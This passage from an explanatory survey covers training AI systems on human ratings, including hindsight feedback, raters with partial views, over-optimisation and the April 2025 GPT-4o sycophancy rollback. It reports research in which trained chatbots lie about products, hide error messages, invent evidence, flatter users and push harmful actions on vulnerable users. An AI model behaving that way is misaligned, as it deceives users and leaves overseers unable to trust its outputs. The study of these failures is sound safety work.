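Errors at that rate would matter more in DLHF than in many uses of preferences, because they become probabilities in the transition model. Suppose the model considers only two outcomes, passing through the wall and stopping. If 18% of answers wrongly favour passing through, the loss is lowest when the model gives that outcome a probability of 0.18. With γ = 0.9 and no slips elsewhere, a robot that keeps driving at the wall until it gets through has an expected return of 0.56 under the model, compared with 0.53 for the real way round. Raters would have to answer correctly about 84% of the time before the real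 route had the higher expected return. More labels would not lower that threshold, although a designer could allow for rater error in the formula, as Christiano and colleagues did.

The 70% figure probably understates how well people would judge a robot passing through a wall, since it comes from total scores and includes many close calls. But RENEW's tests could not show the effect of wrong answers, because the program never gave any.

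WorldModelBench also shows how a measure of realism can end up rewarding task success. A video earns up to three points for following its instruction and one for each physical law it respects. Completing a task earns one point more than partly completing it, and a video loses one point if an object passes through another. A video in which a robot reaches its goal by passing through a solid object therefore scores the same as one in which it stops short. Li and colleagues trained an automated judge on the human labels, then used the sum of its scores to tune a video model. They present example videos with less flickering and better instruction following, but no measurements of a policy.

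### Training simulators on ratings

Several later projects tune video models on ratings at a larger scale, but many of the ratings come from other AI models. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ReWorld*, trained a reward model on about 235,000 preferences that they call consistent with human ones, though the preferences are based on scores from OpenAI's GPT-4o. To check the reward model, five people annotated 300 videos, and its choices matched theirs 85.3% of the time overall. Of its four parts, the one for physical realism matched least often, at 79.1%.

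Training a robot video model on these rewards raised its benchmark score from 54.4 to 61.9. GPT-4o also judged this benchmark, so any consistent error in its judgements could have raised both the rewards and the final score. Some measures of similarity to real video improved, but two standard measures of how closely individual frames match worsened slightly.

In *WorldReward* (2026), two commercial AI models supplied most of the preferences. People corrected selected cases and labelled 760 pairs of videos as a test set. The reward model scores visual quality separately from how well the video follows the user's commands. Training a camera-controlled world model on both rewards improved both.

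These projects place a reward model between the raters and the simulator, which makes reward hacking possible. A video model can learn to produce videos that score well without being realistic. *World Simulation with Video Foundation Models for Physical AI* (2025) found that keeping an ordinary video-prediction loss during this stage reduced reward hacking. The reward covered agreement with the text, motion quality and visual quality, but had no separate score for physics. DLHF has no reward model to exploit, since each label acts directly on the transition probabilities.

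Human viewers preferred the tuned videos on average in *World Simulation with Video Foundation Models for Physical AI*, and *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) reports that raters in a blind study favoured its simulator's rollouts 80% of the time. In *RoboAlign-R1* (2026), training against a judge built from 10,000 annotated examples raised an overall video score by 10.1%, and a blinded human study supported the improvement. Viewers' preference for a video is only indirect evidence that a robot trained in the simulator will act better.

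### Results on real robots

Better simulators can produce better robot policies. *Physical Canvas* (2026) further trained two existing policies in a learned simulator that predicts both images and touch. A learned reward model, not a person, judged whether each simulated attempt had succeeded. The stronger policy's average success on four real tasks rose from 59.1% to 67.5%. Using a version of the simulator with further training for consistency raised it to 70.8%, although success on one task fell from 90.0% to 86.6%. RENEW would need a gain like this second one, but from human judgements of realism instead of training for consistency. It is still an open question whether those judgements can produce a similar gain on a real robot.

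Learned simulators can also be good enough to compare policies. *WoVR+* (2026) ran two policies on each of three tasks, 120 times in the simulator and 120 times on the real robot. The correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.97, which is encouraging but based on only six pairs of rates.

Where a robot can safely act, its own observations can correct a transition model's predictions without a rater. In *Feedback World Model Enables Precise Guidance of Diffusion Policy*, An, Jia and colleagues (2026) track the differences between predicted and observed states and use them to adjust the next prediction, without changing the model's parameters. On seven simulated tasks under unfamiliar conditions, average success rose from 40% to 52%. This gain includes the effect of a second change, which focused the guidance on things the robot can influence. The correction comes only after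 the robot has acted, so it could not prevent the first drive into a wall or off a cliff.

### Errors that look realistic

Raters seem well suited to catching visible violations such as crashes, collapsing shapes and objects inside other objects. They have much less evidence to judge by when a simulation is plausible but wrong. In *DreamTrue* (2026), people watched generated videos of two-armed robots and recorded whether each attempt succeeded, while a conventional physics simulator provided the true outcomes. The baseline video models often showed robots completing tasks after grasps that had really failed. A linear fit to the results implies that a policy that always failed would appear to succeed about 9% of the time. DreamTrue's own model reduced the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points.

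The people in that study accurately reported what the videos showed, so the errors came from the simulation. The study did not ask them whether the videos were realistic, and some might have noticed an odd grasp if it had. But a firm grip and a slipping one can look almost identical until the object falls. If the simulator shows the object rising smoothly with the gripper when it would really have slipped, people comparing videos for realism may not be able to detect the error, and many raters could agree on the false outcome.

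*WorldSimProbe* (2026) gives raters the missing information by showing the reference simulator's video of the same actions beside each generated rollout. Three annotators scored how closely the two agreed for each of 750 rollouts. This makes a false success easy to spot, but someone must first run those actions in the reference environment.

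## Hindsight feedback: when raters judge before the outcome is known

A rater can see that a grip has slipped when the object falls, but may not learn that advice was bad until long after rating it. Suppose a customer asks a chatbot which television to buy and rates the answer at once. She does not yet know whether the television will suit her, so her rating reflects a forecast, based largely on what the chatbot told her. Training the chatbot to raise such ratings can therefore teach it to make customers optimistic, whether or not the televisions they buy suit them.

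*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which fine-tunes a language model on people's ratings or preferences. In its proposed remedy, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, raters see a simulated outcome before they give their judgement.

### The shopping assistant

In the main experiment, a customer chooses between three products, each with a price and eight features. She has a requirement, such as 8K resolution in a television. Only the chatbot can see the full product details, so she has to ask it about them. Her *true utility* is 0 if she buys nothing and −1 if she buys a product that does not meet the requirement. If it does, her utility is the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price she paid. Paying $1,500 when the cheapest suitable television costs $1,000 gives 0.67.

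Suppose none of the three televisions has 8K resolution. If the chatbot tells her so, she buys nothing and her utility is 0. If it falsely claims that the cheapest one does, and she is 90% convinced, she buys it expecting a utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8 but gets −1. Liang and colleagues call the utility expected under her own beliefs the *foresight value*. The *hindsight value* is the utility expected under a world model's probability estimates about the products, which do not depend on what the chatbot told her.

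To collect hindsight feedback, the researchers used four steps:

1. A simulated customer talks to the chatbot and chooses one of the products or none.
2. A world model simulates the outcome, for example whether the television turns out to have 8K resolution.
3. The customer considers both the conversation and the outcome.
4. She compares this experience with a second one and states which service she prefers.

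Immediate feedback leaves out the second step. Llama-3.1-70B, a language model from Meta, simulated the customer and the outcomes, while smaller Llama models served as the chatbots. The researchers trained the chatbots on 10,000 preferences per task with two standard algorithms, PPO, which trains the chatbot against a fitted reward model, and DPO, which fits the chatbot to the preferences directly. The table shows results for one chatbot, with satisfaction rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

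| Feedback and algorithm | Satisfaction | True utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Immediate, PPO | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight, PPO | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Immediate, DPO | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| Hindsight, DPO | 0.35 | 0.18 |

When the chatbot was trained with PPO on immediate feedback, customers were almost perfectly satisfied, but at least 71% of them must have bought something unsuitable, because no other outcome has a negative utility. They would have done better to buy nothing. In one case where no television had 8K resolution, a chatbot trained on immediate feedback claimed that two did, while one trained on hindsight feedback said that none did. Liang and colleagues found the same pattern when the chatbots recommended restaurants and online courses.

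### Tests with people

The researchers recruited 200 people to use the chatbots in ten shopping scenarios. In each scenario, ten people used a chatbot trained on immediate feedback and ten used one trained on hindsight feedback. Participants received a requirement, asked about features and prices, read answers that the chatbot had generated in advance, and decided whether to buy. Everyone rated the service, and buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone then gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

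| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Satisfaction before the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, measured by returns | 64% | 23% |

Judged by the first ratings alone, the two chatbots were about equally good. The difference in utility was highly significant (p = 4 × 10⁻⁸), but the test treats all participants as independent, even though each group of ten shared the same prepared answers. The study also tested only the finished chatbots, which were trained on feedback from language models. Feedback from people might have led to different chatbots.

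People who did not buy learned nothing new before their second rating, so they would not have found out if the chatbot had wrongly talked them out of a suitable product. This limited hindsight therefore protects customers better against false promises than against false warnings.

### When the simulator is wrong

A simulator that supplies the hindsight will make mistakes. Liang and colleagues argue that these mistakes give the chatbot no incentive to distort anything, because the simulator can make its predictions without seeing the conversation. The television's simulated resolution stays the same however persuasive the chatbot is. When the researchers used the chatbot's own, much weaker model as the simulator, true utility under PPO fell only from 0.18 to 0.12.

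But the chatbot can still exploit the simulator's errors by steering customers towards products that the simulator overrates. Suppose a television's description does not mention its resolution. One such television in ten has 8K, but the simulator reports it for six in ten. If the chatbot recommends this television and no cheaper one is suitable, the average simulated utility is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and the average real utility is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. An honest answer that leads to no purchase has a utility of 0 in both cases. Hindsight feedback would therefore favour the bad recommendation. This is model exploitation, similar to what the Doom controller did with the fireballs. Such errors can occur for particular products even when the average utility with a weak simulator is good.

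The simulation also has to run for long enough. Liang and colleagues prove that if a rater sees the first N steps of what follows, the later steps can change the difference in return between two runs by at most

γᴺ⁺¹ (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, this limit is 3.1 for 10 steps and 0.05 for 50. The theorem concerns only how far the rater sees and assumes that what she sees is accurate.

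### Raters who see part of what happened

Even after the outcome, a rater may not know everything that led to it. An agent that works on a computer may run hundreds of commands while the rater reads only a log. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed what RLHF learns from such raters. They assume that the rater forms a belief about what might have happened, given the log, and compares runs by their expected return under this belief. Ordinary RLHF fits a reward model as if she had seen everything. Even with unlimited comparisons, it therefore learns each run's *apparent return*:

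apparent return = true return + overestimate − underestimate

Training then favours the policy with the highest apparent return. If this is not the one with the highest true return, the equation implies that the rater overestimates it more than the best policy, underestimates it less, or both, provided that the same events always produce the same log. Lang and colleagues call the first case *deceptive inflation*, in which the policy looks better because the rater overestimates it more. The second is *overjustification*, in which the policy gives up true return and the rater underestimates it less. They compare overjustification to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much work she has done, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

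In their simplest example, an agent installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on graphics cards. The drivers are worth 1 point and CUDA is worth another 10, while a failed installation loses 5. The agent can also hide error messages, but a failure then loses 6 points because the user dislikes not being told. After a hidden failure, the log looks the same as if the agent had stopped after installing the drivers.

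Suppose a rater who sees this log considers both explanations equally likely. Stopping is worth 1 and a hidden failure is worth 1 − 6 = −5, so she values the log at their average, −2. A visible failure is worth 1 − 5 = −4. Hiding the errors therefore makes a failure look better by 2, although it is actually worse by 1. The table gives the average returns for two cases. In the first, the installation succeeds half the time. In the second, it succeeds one time in ten and the rater is 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure.

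| Policy | True, first case | Apparent, first case | True, second case | Apparent, second case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Install CUDA, errors shown | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Install CUDA, errors hidden | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first case, hiding errors has the highest apparent return, so training selects it, which is deceptive inflation. Training would select showing errors only if the rater were more than 83% sure that a failure had occurred when the log showed no errors.

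In the second case, the rater is suspicious enough, but the best policy is to stop after installing the drivers, and her suspicion makes stopping look very bad to her. A visible failure looks better to her than a silent log, so training selects an installation that will probably fail. This error is called overjustification, and a more suspicious rater can cause it while preventing the error in the first case.

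### When the true reward can be recovered

Lang and colleagues also ask whether developers could correct for the rater's limited view if they knew exactly what she sees and believes. They could then look for returns that explain her choices when averaged over her beliefs. This recovers the true returns, up to an added constant, unless a different set of returns would lead to the same choices. Lang and colleagues call the freedom that remains the *ambiguity*:

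ambiguity = ker B ∩ im Γ

Here B is the matrix of the rater's beliefs, and Γ adds up the rewards along each run. The ambiguity consists of all changes to the returns that some reward function could produce (the image of Γ) and that average to zero under these beliefs for every log (the kernel of B).

In another example, the returns can be determined without ambiguity. An agent installs the programming language Python, worth 1, and can then add the Python library NumPy, worth another 5. A successful NumPy installation leaves no message, so the log looks the same as if the agent had stopped after Python. A rater who thinks both cases are equally likely gives this log a value of 3.5. Runs with unambiguous logs show that stopping after Python is worth 1. Solving 0.5 × 1 + 0.5x = 3.5 then gives the correct return for a silent success, x = 6.

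In the CUDA example, ambiguity remains because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent turned error messages off. Both kinds of success are worth 11. But if the rater considers them equally likely, the rater would make the same choices if success were worth 21 with messages off and 1 with messages on. An agent trained on those returns would turn the messages off, and more comparisons could not correct it.

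The researchers tested four cases with a simulated rater. Ordinary RLHF never found the best policy, while modelling the rater's view led to it in three cases. They attribute one of these three successes to luck, since the theory predicted ambiguity there too. They also prove that, where there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the returns.

This method would be much harder to use in practice, because people do not form beliefs about every detail of a computer's state, and their beliefs differ. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling only what raters expect about the features that affect reward. Another option is to combine cheap ratings from people with a partial view and expensive ratings from people who can see everything. Their analysis also leaves out systems that, like the shopping assistant, tell the rater what happened and so have another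 way to influence her belief.

### An experiment with misled raters

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used human participants to test whether RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing. In one task, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and argued for its choice. In the other task, a model wrote short programs.

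For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one fitted to human judgements of similar arguments and the other to general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. For programming, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise. This imitated the human raters, who in a pilot study had mostly relied on two or three simple tests of their own.

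The researchers then recruited 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to judge the answers, and 10 students with Python experience to judge the programs. Each group saw outputs for 250 problems, produced before and after training, without knowing which were which. Raters had three minutes to judge an answer, with the passage in front of them, or ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run.

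| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the models' answers and programs were hardly more likely to be correct. The answers contained more convincing invented evidence and more consistent arguments. Wrong programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the raters wrote.

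This training may not have been typical. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it cut the passages to fewer than 500 tokens before giving them to the model. They estimate that the shortened passages lacked the information needed to answer 86 to 88% of the questions. The reward models received no passages. The model could therefore seldom work out the right answer, and its reward depended on how plausible its argument sounded.

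Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for questions with the general reward. They supplied the full passages, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. The share of correct answers rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased, the opposite of the original result.

However, their rerun does not establish that the missing text caused the original result. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. In their summary, they attribute the original result entirely to the missing information, which is a stronger claim than this test supports. They did not repeat the human study, the training with the task-specific reward, or the programming task, where the code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

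According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers defended the missing information as realistic for human evaluation. The criticism does not affect the finding that people approved more wrong answers from the trained models. But the experiment is better evidence of what happens when the reward model cannot check the facts, as in Lang and colleagues' theory, than of what RLHF usually does. Chandna and colleagues still accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and note that misleading behaviour has already appeared in production systems trained on user feedback.

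### Why more raters do not help

Everyone who reads the CUDA log lacks the same information, so averaging their judgments cannot remove the error, just as it could not for the raters misled by the camera angle. In the first case, a hidden failure appears to be worth 2 more than a visible one, so the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that 88% of raters will prefer it. It would not help if some raters were more suspicious than others, because even someone who is 80% sure that the log hides a failure values it at −3.8, still above the −4 for a visible one.

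Training makes the problem worse by favouring whatever most raters wrongly approve. The error rate rose for 71%, 76% and 90% of raters in Wen and colleagues' three settings, so a few gullible raters cannot explain the result.

A majority vote could even increase the error. Suppose five people judge each wrong answer, they err independently, and all wrong answers are equally convincing. At the rates measured for questions with the general reward, the majority would approve 44% of wrong answers before training, slightly fewer than the 46.7% for a single rater. After training, the majority would approve 84%, compared with 70.2% for a single rater. Voting helps only when each rater is more likely to be right than wrong, and after this training each rater was more likely to approve a wrong answer than reject it.

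## User ratings as the training target: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

Wen and colleagues' experiment had 45 raters, whereas ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025. OpenAI trained that month's update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind the chatbot, partly on ratings from its users. The updated model flattered people and agreed with them so readily that OpenAI withdrew it within days. OpenAI explained what went wrong in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on 29 April and, in more detail, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* on 2 May.

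### The release and the rollback

OpenAI trains its chat models on a weighted mixture of reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful, and whether users like it. The April update combined several changes involving user feedback, the model's memory of earlier conversations, and fresher training data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers.

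Before the release, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions, and the results generally looked good. It also gave the new model to a small number of users in an A/B test, a trial that compares two versions, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of them explicitly mentioned sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, and some were more worried about tone and style. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy. It released the model based on the positive results, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

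OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI responded on Sunday by changing the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The A/B test, which measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, was a weaker check than it seems. The update had trained the model partly to earn thumbs-up, so a good result was likely whether or not the answers had improved.

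### What OpenAI knew and what it suspected

OpenAI knows first-hand which signals it added, which tests it ran, and when it withdrew the model, but it was much less certain about what caused the sycophancy. In its first account, it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In its second, three days later, it gave an "early assessment" that each of the changes "may have played a part". It believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Neither account reports a comparison with a model trained with all the other changes but without the thumbs signal.

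It is also unclear how new the signal was. OpenAI's first account describes thumbs ratings as an ordinary part of how the company shapes its models, and OpenAI did not explain in either account how the new signal differed from that earlier use. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT 4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, however, took the second account to mean that OpenAI had never before used thumbs data as an additional reward. He said it was risky to include thumbs-up data at all.

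An example shows how the suspected mechanism would work. Suppose the primary signal gives a careful answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while user ratings give them 0.4 and 0.9. If user ratings have 30% of the weight, the careful answer scores 0.68 and the flattering one 0.62. At 40%, the careful answer scores 0.64 and the flattering one 0.66. A modest change in the weights alone can therefore reverse which answer training favours.

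OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even small updates. In its first account, it had said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction, a step towards the hindsight feedback that Liang and colleagues proposed.

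### A true score that rises and then falls

A reward model fitted to ratings can go wrong even if the ratings are sound. Training against it at first improves both the language model's score and its real performance. Beyond some point, the score keeps rising while real performance falls. Researchers call this *over-optimisation*, a gradual form of reward hacking.

Tracing this with people would take an enormous number of labels, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They treated its score, the *gold* score, as the truth. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. They kept 10% of these pairs for testing and used the rest to train *proxy* reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised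 a language model against a proxy and tracked both scores.

They did this in two ways, by ordinary reinforcement learning and by *best-of-n sampling*, in which the language model writes n answers and the proxy selects the one it scores highest. A larger n means harder optimisation.

To measure how far optimisation had moved the language model from its starting point, they used the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. If π₀(y) is the original probability of answer y and π(y) is the new one, then

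KL = Σ π(y) ln (π(y) / π₀(y))

A model that gave two answers equally often and now gives one of them 90% of the time has moved by 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2, or about 0.37. A model that now always gives an answer it used to give once in 10,000 times has moved by ln 10,000, or 9.2. For best-of-n there is a formula:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

With d for the square root of this distance, the gold score under best-of-n closely followed the curve

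R(d) = d(α − βd)

α sets how fast the score rises at first, and β sets how strongly over-optimisation lowers it. The slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so the score peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). For example, if α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2, which corresponds to a KL of 4 and about 147 answers to choose from.

| Answers to choose from (n) | KL | d | Gold score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
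| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.67 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.76 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.53 |

The proxy's score rises all the way down the table, so someone who looked only at that column would choose the last row. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it held when they tested it up to n = 60,000. For reinforcement learning they found a similar curve, d(α − β ln d). Reinforcement learning uses far more KL for the same improvement, so knowing a safe distance for one method doesn't help much in choosing one for the other.

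Gao and colleagues think the fall in the true score comes mainly from answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, longer answers may have been better throughout that data, so the proxy keeps rewarding length even when extra length no longer helps. Random error in the proxy cannot explain the fall. If the proxy score were the true score plus independent noise of the same variance, both normally distributed, then choosing answers with higher proxy scores would raise the average true score half as much as the proxy score, and never lower it.

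In the experiment, the gold model's labels were correct by definition, so Gao and colleagues could not study labels that fail to match what people really want, which they name as their main limitation. This matters for GPT-4o because a thumbs-up may be such a label. A reward model that predicted users' ratings perfectly could still train a chatbot to flatter them. OpenAI published no curve like the experiment's, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the problem came from a poor model of the ratings and how much from the ratings themselves.

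### Newer measurements

Gao and colleagues worked with GPT-3 models, and their results are now partly of historical interest. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and asked how far the amount of preference data limits what optimisation can achieve. In their simplified model, the gain in true reward can be at most

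σ √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread of true rewards, K the KL that training may use up, M the number of comparisons, and p the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. If p is 0.01, then 100,000 comparisons can support a KL of about 7.6. Moving further cannot raise this ceiling, and it gives errors in the proxy more room to do harm.

The returns on more data are therefore very small. In the experiments, the highest gold score grew roughly in line with √(ln M). Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises this quantity from 2.5 to 3.6, and raising it by the same amount again would take about 1.2 billion comparisons. The slowdown is better established than the exact formula, since plain ln M fitted the smallest proxies about equally well. The pattern also held when random noise changed a third of the labels. Aouad and colleagues picked or reweighted answers from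 a fixed pool, and did not test the pattern with human preferences or by training a policy.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, did train policies, though small ones, and again saw severe over-optimisation after a single round of labelling. When the policy moved far enough from the starting model, the gold score fell below its initial value. Such a fall need not occur in every training run, since accuracy rose with the reward in Chandna and colleagues' rerun of the question-answering experiment. The recent work supports the basic effect, but its size seems to depend on the data, the reward model and the length of training.

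### Low error, bad policy

Developers usually judge a reward model by its average error on data like its training data. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that this can be misleading. For any given set of conditions, a low enough error guarantees a good policy. But for any level of error a developer accepts, there are realistic data distributions under which a reward model reaches that level and still leads to a policy with high *regret*, meaning that its true return falls far short of the best possible. This happens because a state that is rare in the data adds little to the average error, but training the policy may make that state common.

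Suppose a chatbot gives careful answers, worth 0.7, and vague ones, worth 0.5, about equally often. Once in 10,000 times it tells a user that a reckless plan is brilliant, which is worth 0. The reward model scores the first two kinds of answer correctly but gives the third a 1. Its average error is only 0.0001, but the policy with the highest predicted reward calls every reckless plan brilliant, and its regret is 0.7. The average error would have to be below 0.00007 to guarantee that the careful answer ranks first. If the answers praising reckless plans were ten times rarer in the data, the average error would be ten times lower, but the policy's regret would still be 0.7.

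The usual safeguard is to subtract λ × KL from the reward, so that the policy pays for moving away from its starting point. The best policy then gives each answer a probability proportional to

π₀(y) exp(R̂(y)/λ)

where R̂ is the reward model's score. In the example, this leads to the following results.

| Penalty λ | Share of reckless praise | Reward model's score | True score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
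| No training | 0.01% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 0.4% | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| 0.05 | 7.3% | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| 0.03 | 81% | 0.94 | 0.13 |
| 0 | 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 |

A strong penalty works well here, but a slightly different one can be disastrous, and the reward model's score doesn't show where that change occurs. Fluri and colleagues prove that similar mismatches can still occur with penalties of this kind.

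### Users who reward harmful answers

Reckless praise could also be rare because only a few people reward it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In a therapy setting, some users approved when the chatbot encouraged violence, theft or drug use that already tempted them. The researchers called these users "gameable" and gave them background descriptions suggesting they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The other users were independent-minded and gave more sensible feedback.

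Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encourage the harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This happened even when the background descriptions did not explicitly call the users gullible.

To calculate the incentive, suppose gameable users approve of 90% of harmful answers and 30% of good ones, while other users approve of 10% of harmful answers and 80% of good ones.

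| Chatbot's behaviour | Average approval |
| --- | --- |
| Harmful answers for everyone | 11.6% |
| Good answers for everyone | 79.0% |
| Harmful answers for gameable users only | 80.2% |

Treating every user badly would sharply lower ratings, but a developer who looked at average satisfaction would see a small improvement from treating 2% of users badly.

With 2% gameable users, the trained model also scored no differently from the original on benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity. Mixing safety data into the training, up to three quarters of the total, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the benchmark scores, so the model looked safer than it was. The researchers also had a second language model remove harmful conversations from the training data, which often helped. But in a booking task where users could not see that a reservation had failed, this filtering led the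 chatbot to stop claiming false successes and instead use deception to talk users out of the trip.

Williams and colleagues used simulated users and wrote the instructions that made some of them reward harmful behavior. The study therefore cannot show how common such users are or whether commercial chatbots behave this way. It does show that training can produce a model that identifies and exploits a small group of such users if the conversation reveals who they are. GPT-4o's flattery was widespread enough for OpenAI to notice in two days. Flattery that appeared only with a small, vulnerable minority would probably have taken much longer to find.

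### Ensembles of reward models

The remedies for a faulty reward model resemble those for a faulty transition model. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated Gao and colleagues' design with ensembles of five proxies, and with a quarter of the labels wrong in some tests to imitate human disagreement. They compared three ways of combining the scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement,

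average − λ × variance

Suppose four of five reward models wrongly score a flattering answer 4, the fifth scores it −1, and all five score a careful answer 2. Averaging selects the flattering answer, because its mean score is 3. Both cautious methods select the careful answer, which scores 2 under each. The flattering answer's lowest score is −1, and its penalised score, with a variance of 4 and λ = 0.5, is 3 − 0.5 × 4 = 1.

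With best-of-n sampling, the two cautious methods showed no over-optimisation, but averaging still did when labels were noisy. Ensembles improved the final gold score over a single reward model by about 30% with clean labels and by up to about 75% with noisy ones. In reinforcement learning, the cautious methods reduced over-optimisation but prevented it only with a small KL penalty.

An ensemble of reward models would still make the errors that all its members share, as the ensembles tested by Eisenstein and colleagues did. If most users like flattery, their ratings would cause such an error. The wrong labels in Coste and colleagues' experiment were random, so it did not test for shared errors.

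Ensembles of language models also take more memory and computing time, as *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) points out. Designs that need less of both, some of which *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews, have the members share most of one network or average their parameters into a single model. In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, averaging the parameters of reward models from successive rounds worked about as well as running them all as an ensemble, but neither did better than using only the latest one.

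### Penalties for leaving the data

KL penalties are standard in this kind of training, but the evidence that they work on their own is mixed. Gao and colleagues found that a penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. It kept the policy from going as far past the peak but did not produce a better policy at any given distance. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. In Coste and colleagues' experiments, preventing over-optimisation took a penalty 20 times larger with a single reward model than with an ensemble, and the larger penalty noticeably reduced performance.

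A KL penalty also keeps the model close to its starting point, so if the starting model already flatters people, the penalty preserves the flattery. Because KL is averaged over all conversations, a policy can change completely for a few users and incur little penalty. If an answer's probability rises from 1% to 100% for 2% of users, the average KL is only 0.02 × ln 100, or about 0.09.

### Fresh labels

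A more direct remedy for missing data is to collect new labels on what the current policy does, refit the reward model, and train again. Wolf and colleagues did this for four rounds, each time using a gold model with 7 billion parameters to label answers to 1,000 instructions. The proxies had 70 or 160 million parameters. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed from round to round, and the fourth policy kept a positive gold score at distances where the first policy's score had collapsed. Most of the benefit came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

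Refitting the reward model on labels from all rounds worked better than using only the newest. Restarting the policy from the original model each round was the most reliable choice, because a policy that had already over-optimised often failed to recover, even under a better reward model.

Fresh labels correct the reward model only if they rate the new behaviour correctly. The labels from Wolf and colleagues' gold model were correct by definition. Williams and colleagues also collected new feedback on the latest model in every round, but the harmful behaviour grew because the new ratings rewarded it again. A company that keeps retraining on thumbs ratings would have the same problem wherever its users like answers that are bad for them.

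### Checks kept out of training

Developers can also hold back a measurement that they never use as a reward. Held-out preference data are the most common choice, but they usually come from the same raters and starting model as the training data, so they share the weaknesses of both. In the example of reckless praise, a held-out set of 1,000 answers would have about a 90% chance of containing no cases. Wolf and colleagues point out that average scores on held-out data can miss errors among the highest-scoring answers, which are the ones training moves towards. They instead compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores, and found that the two diverged again as training further changed the policy.

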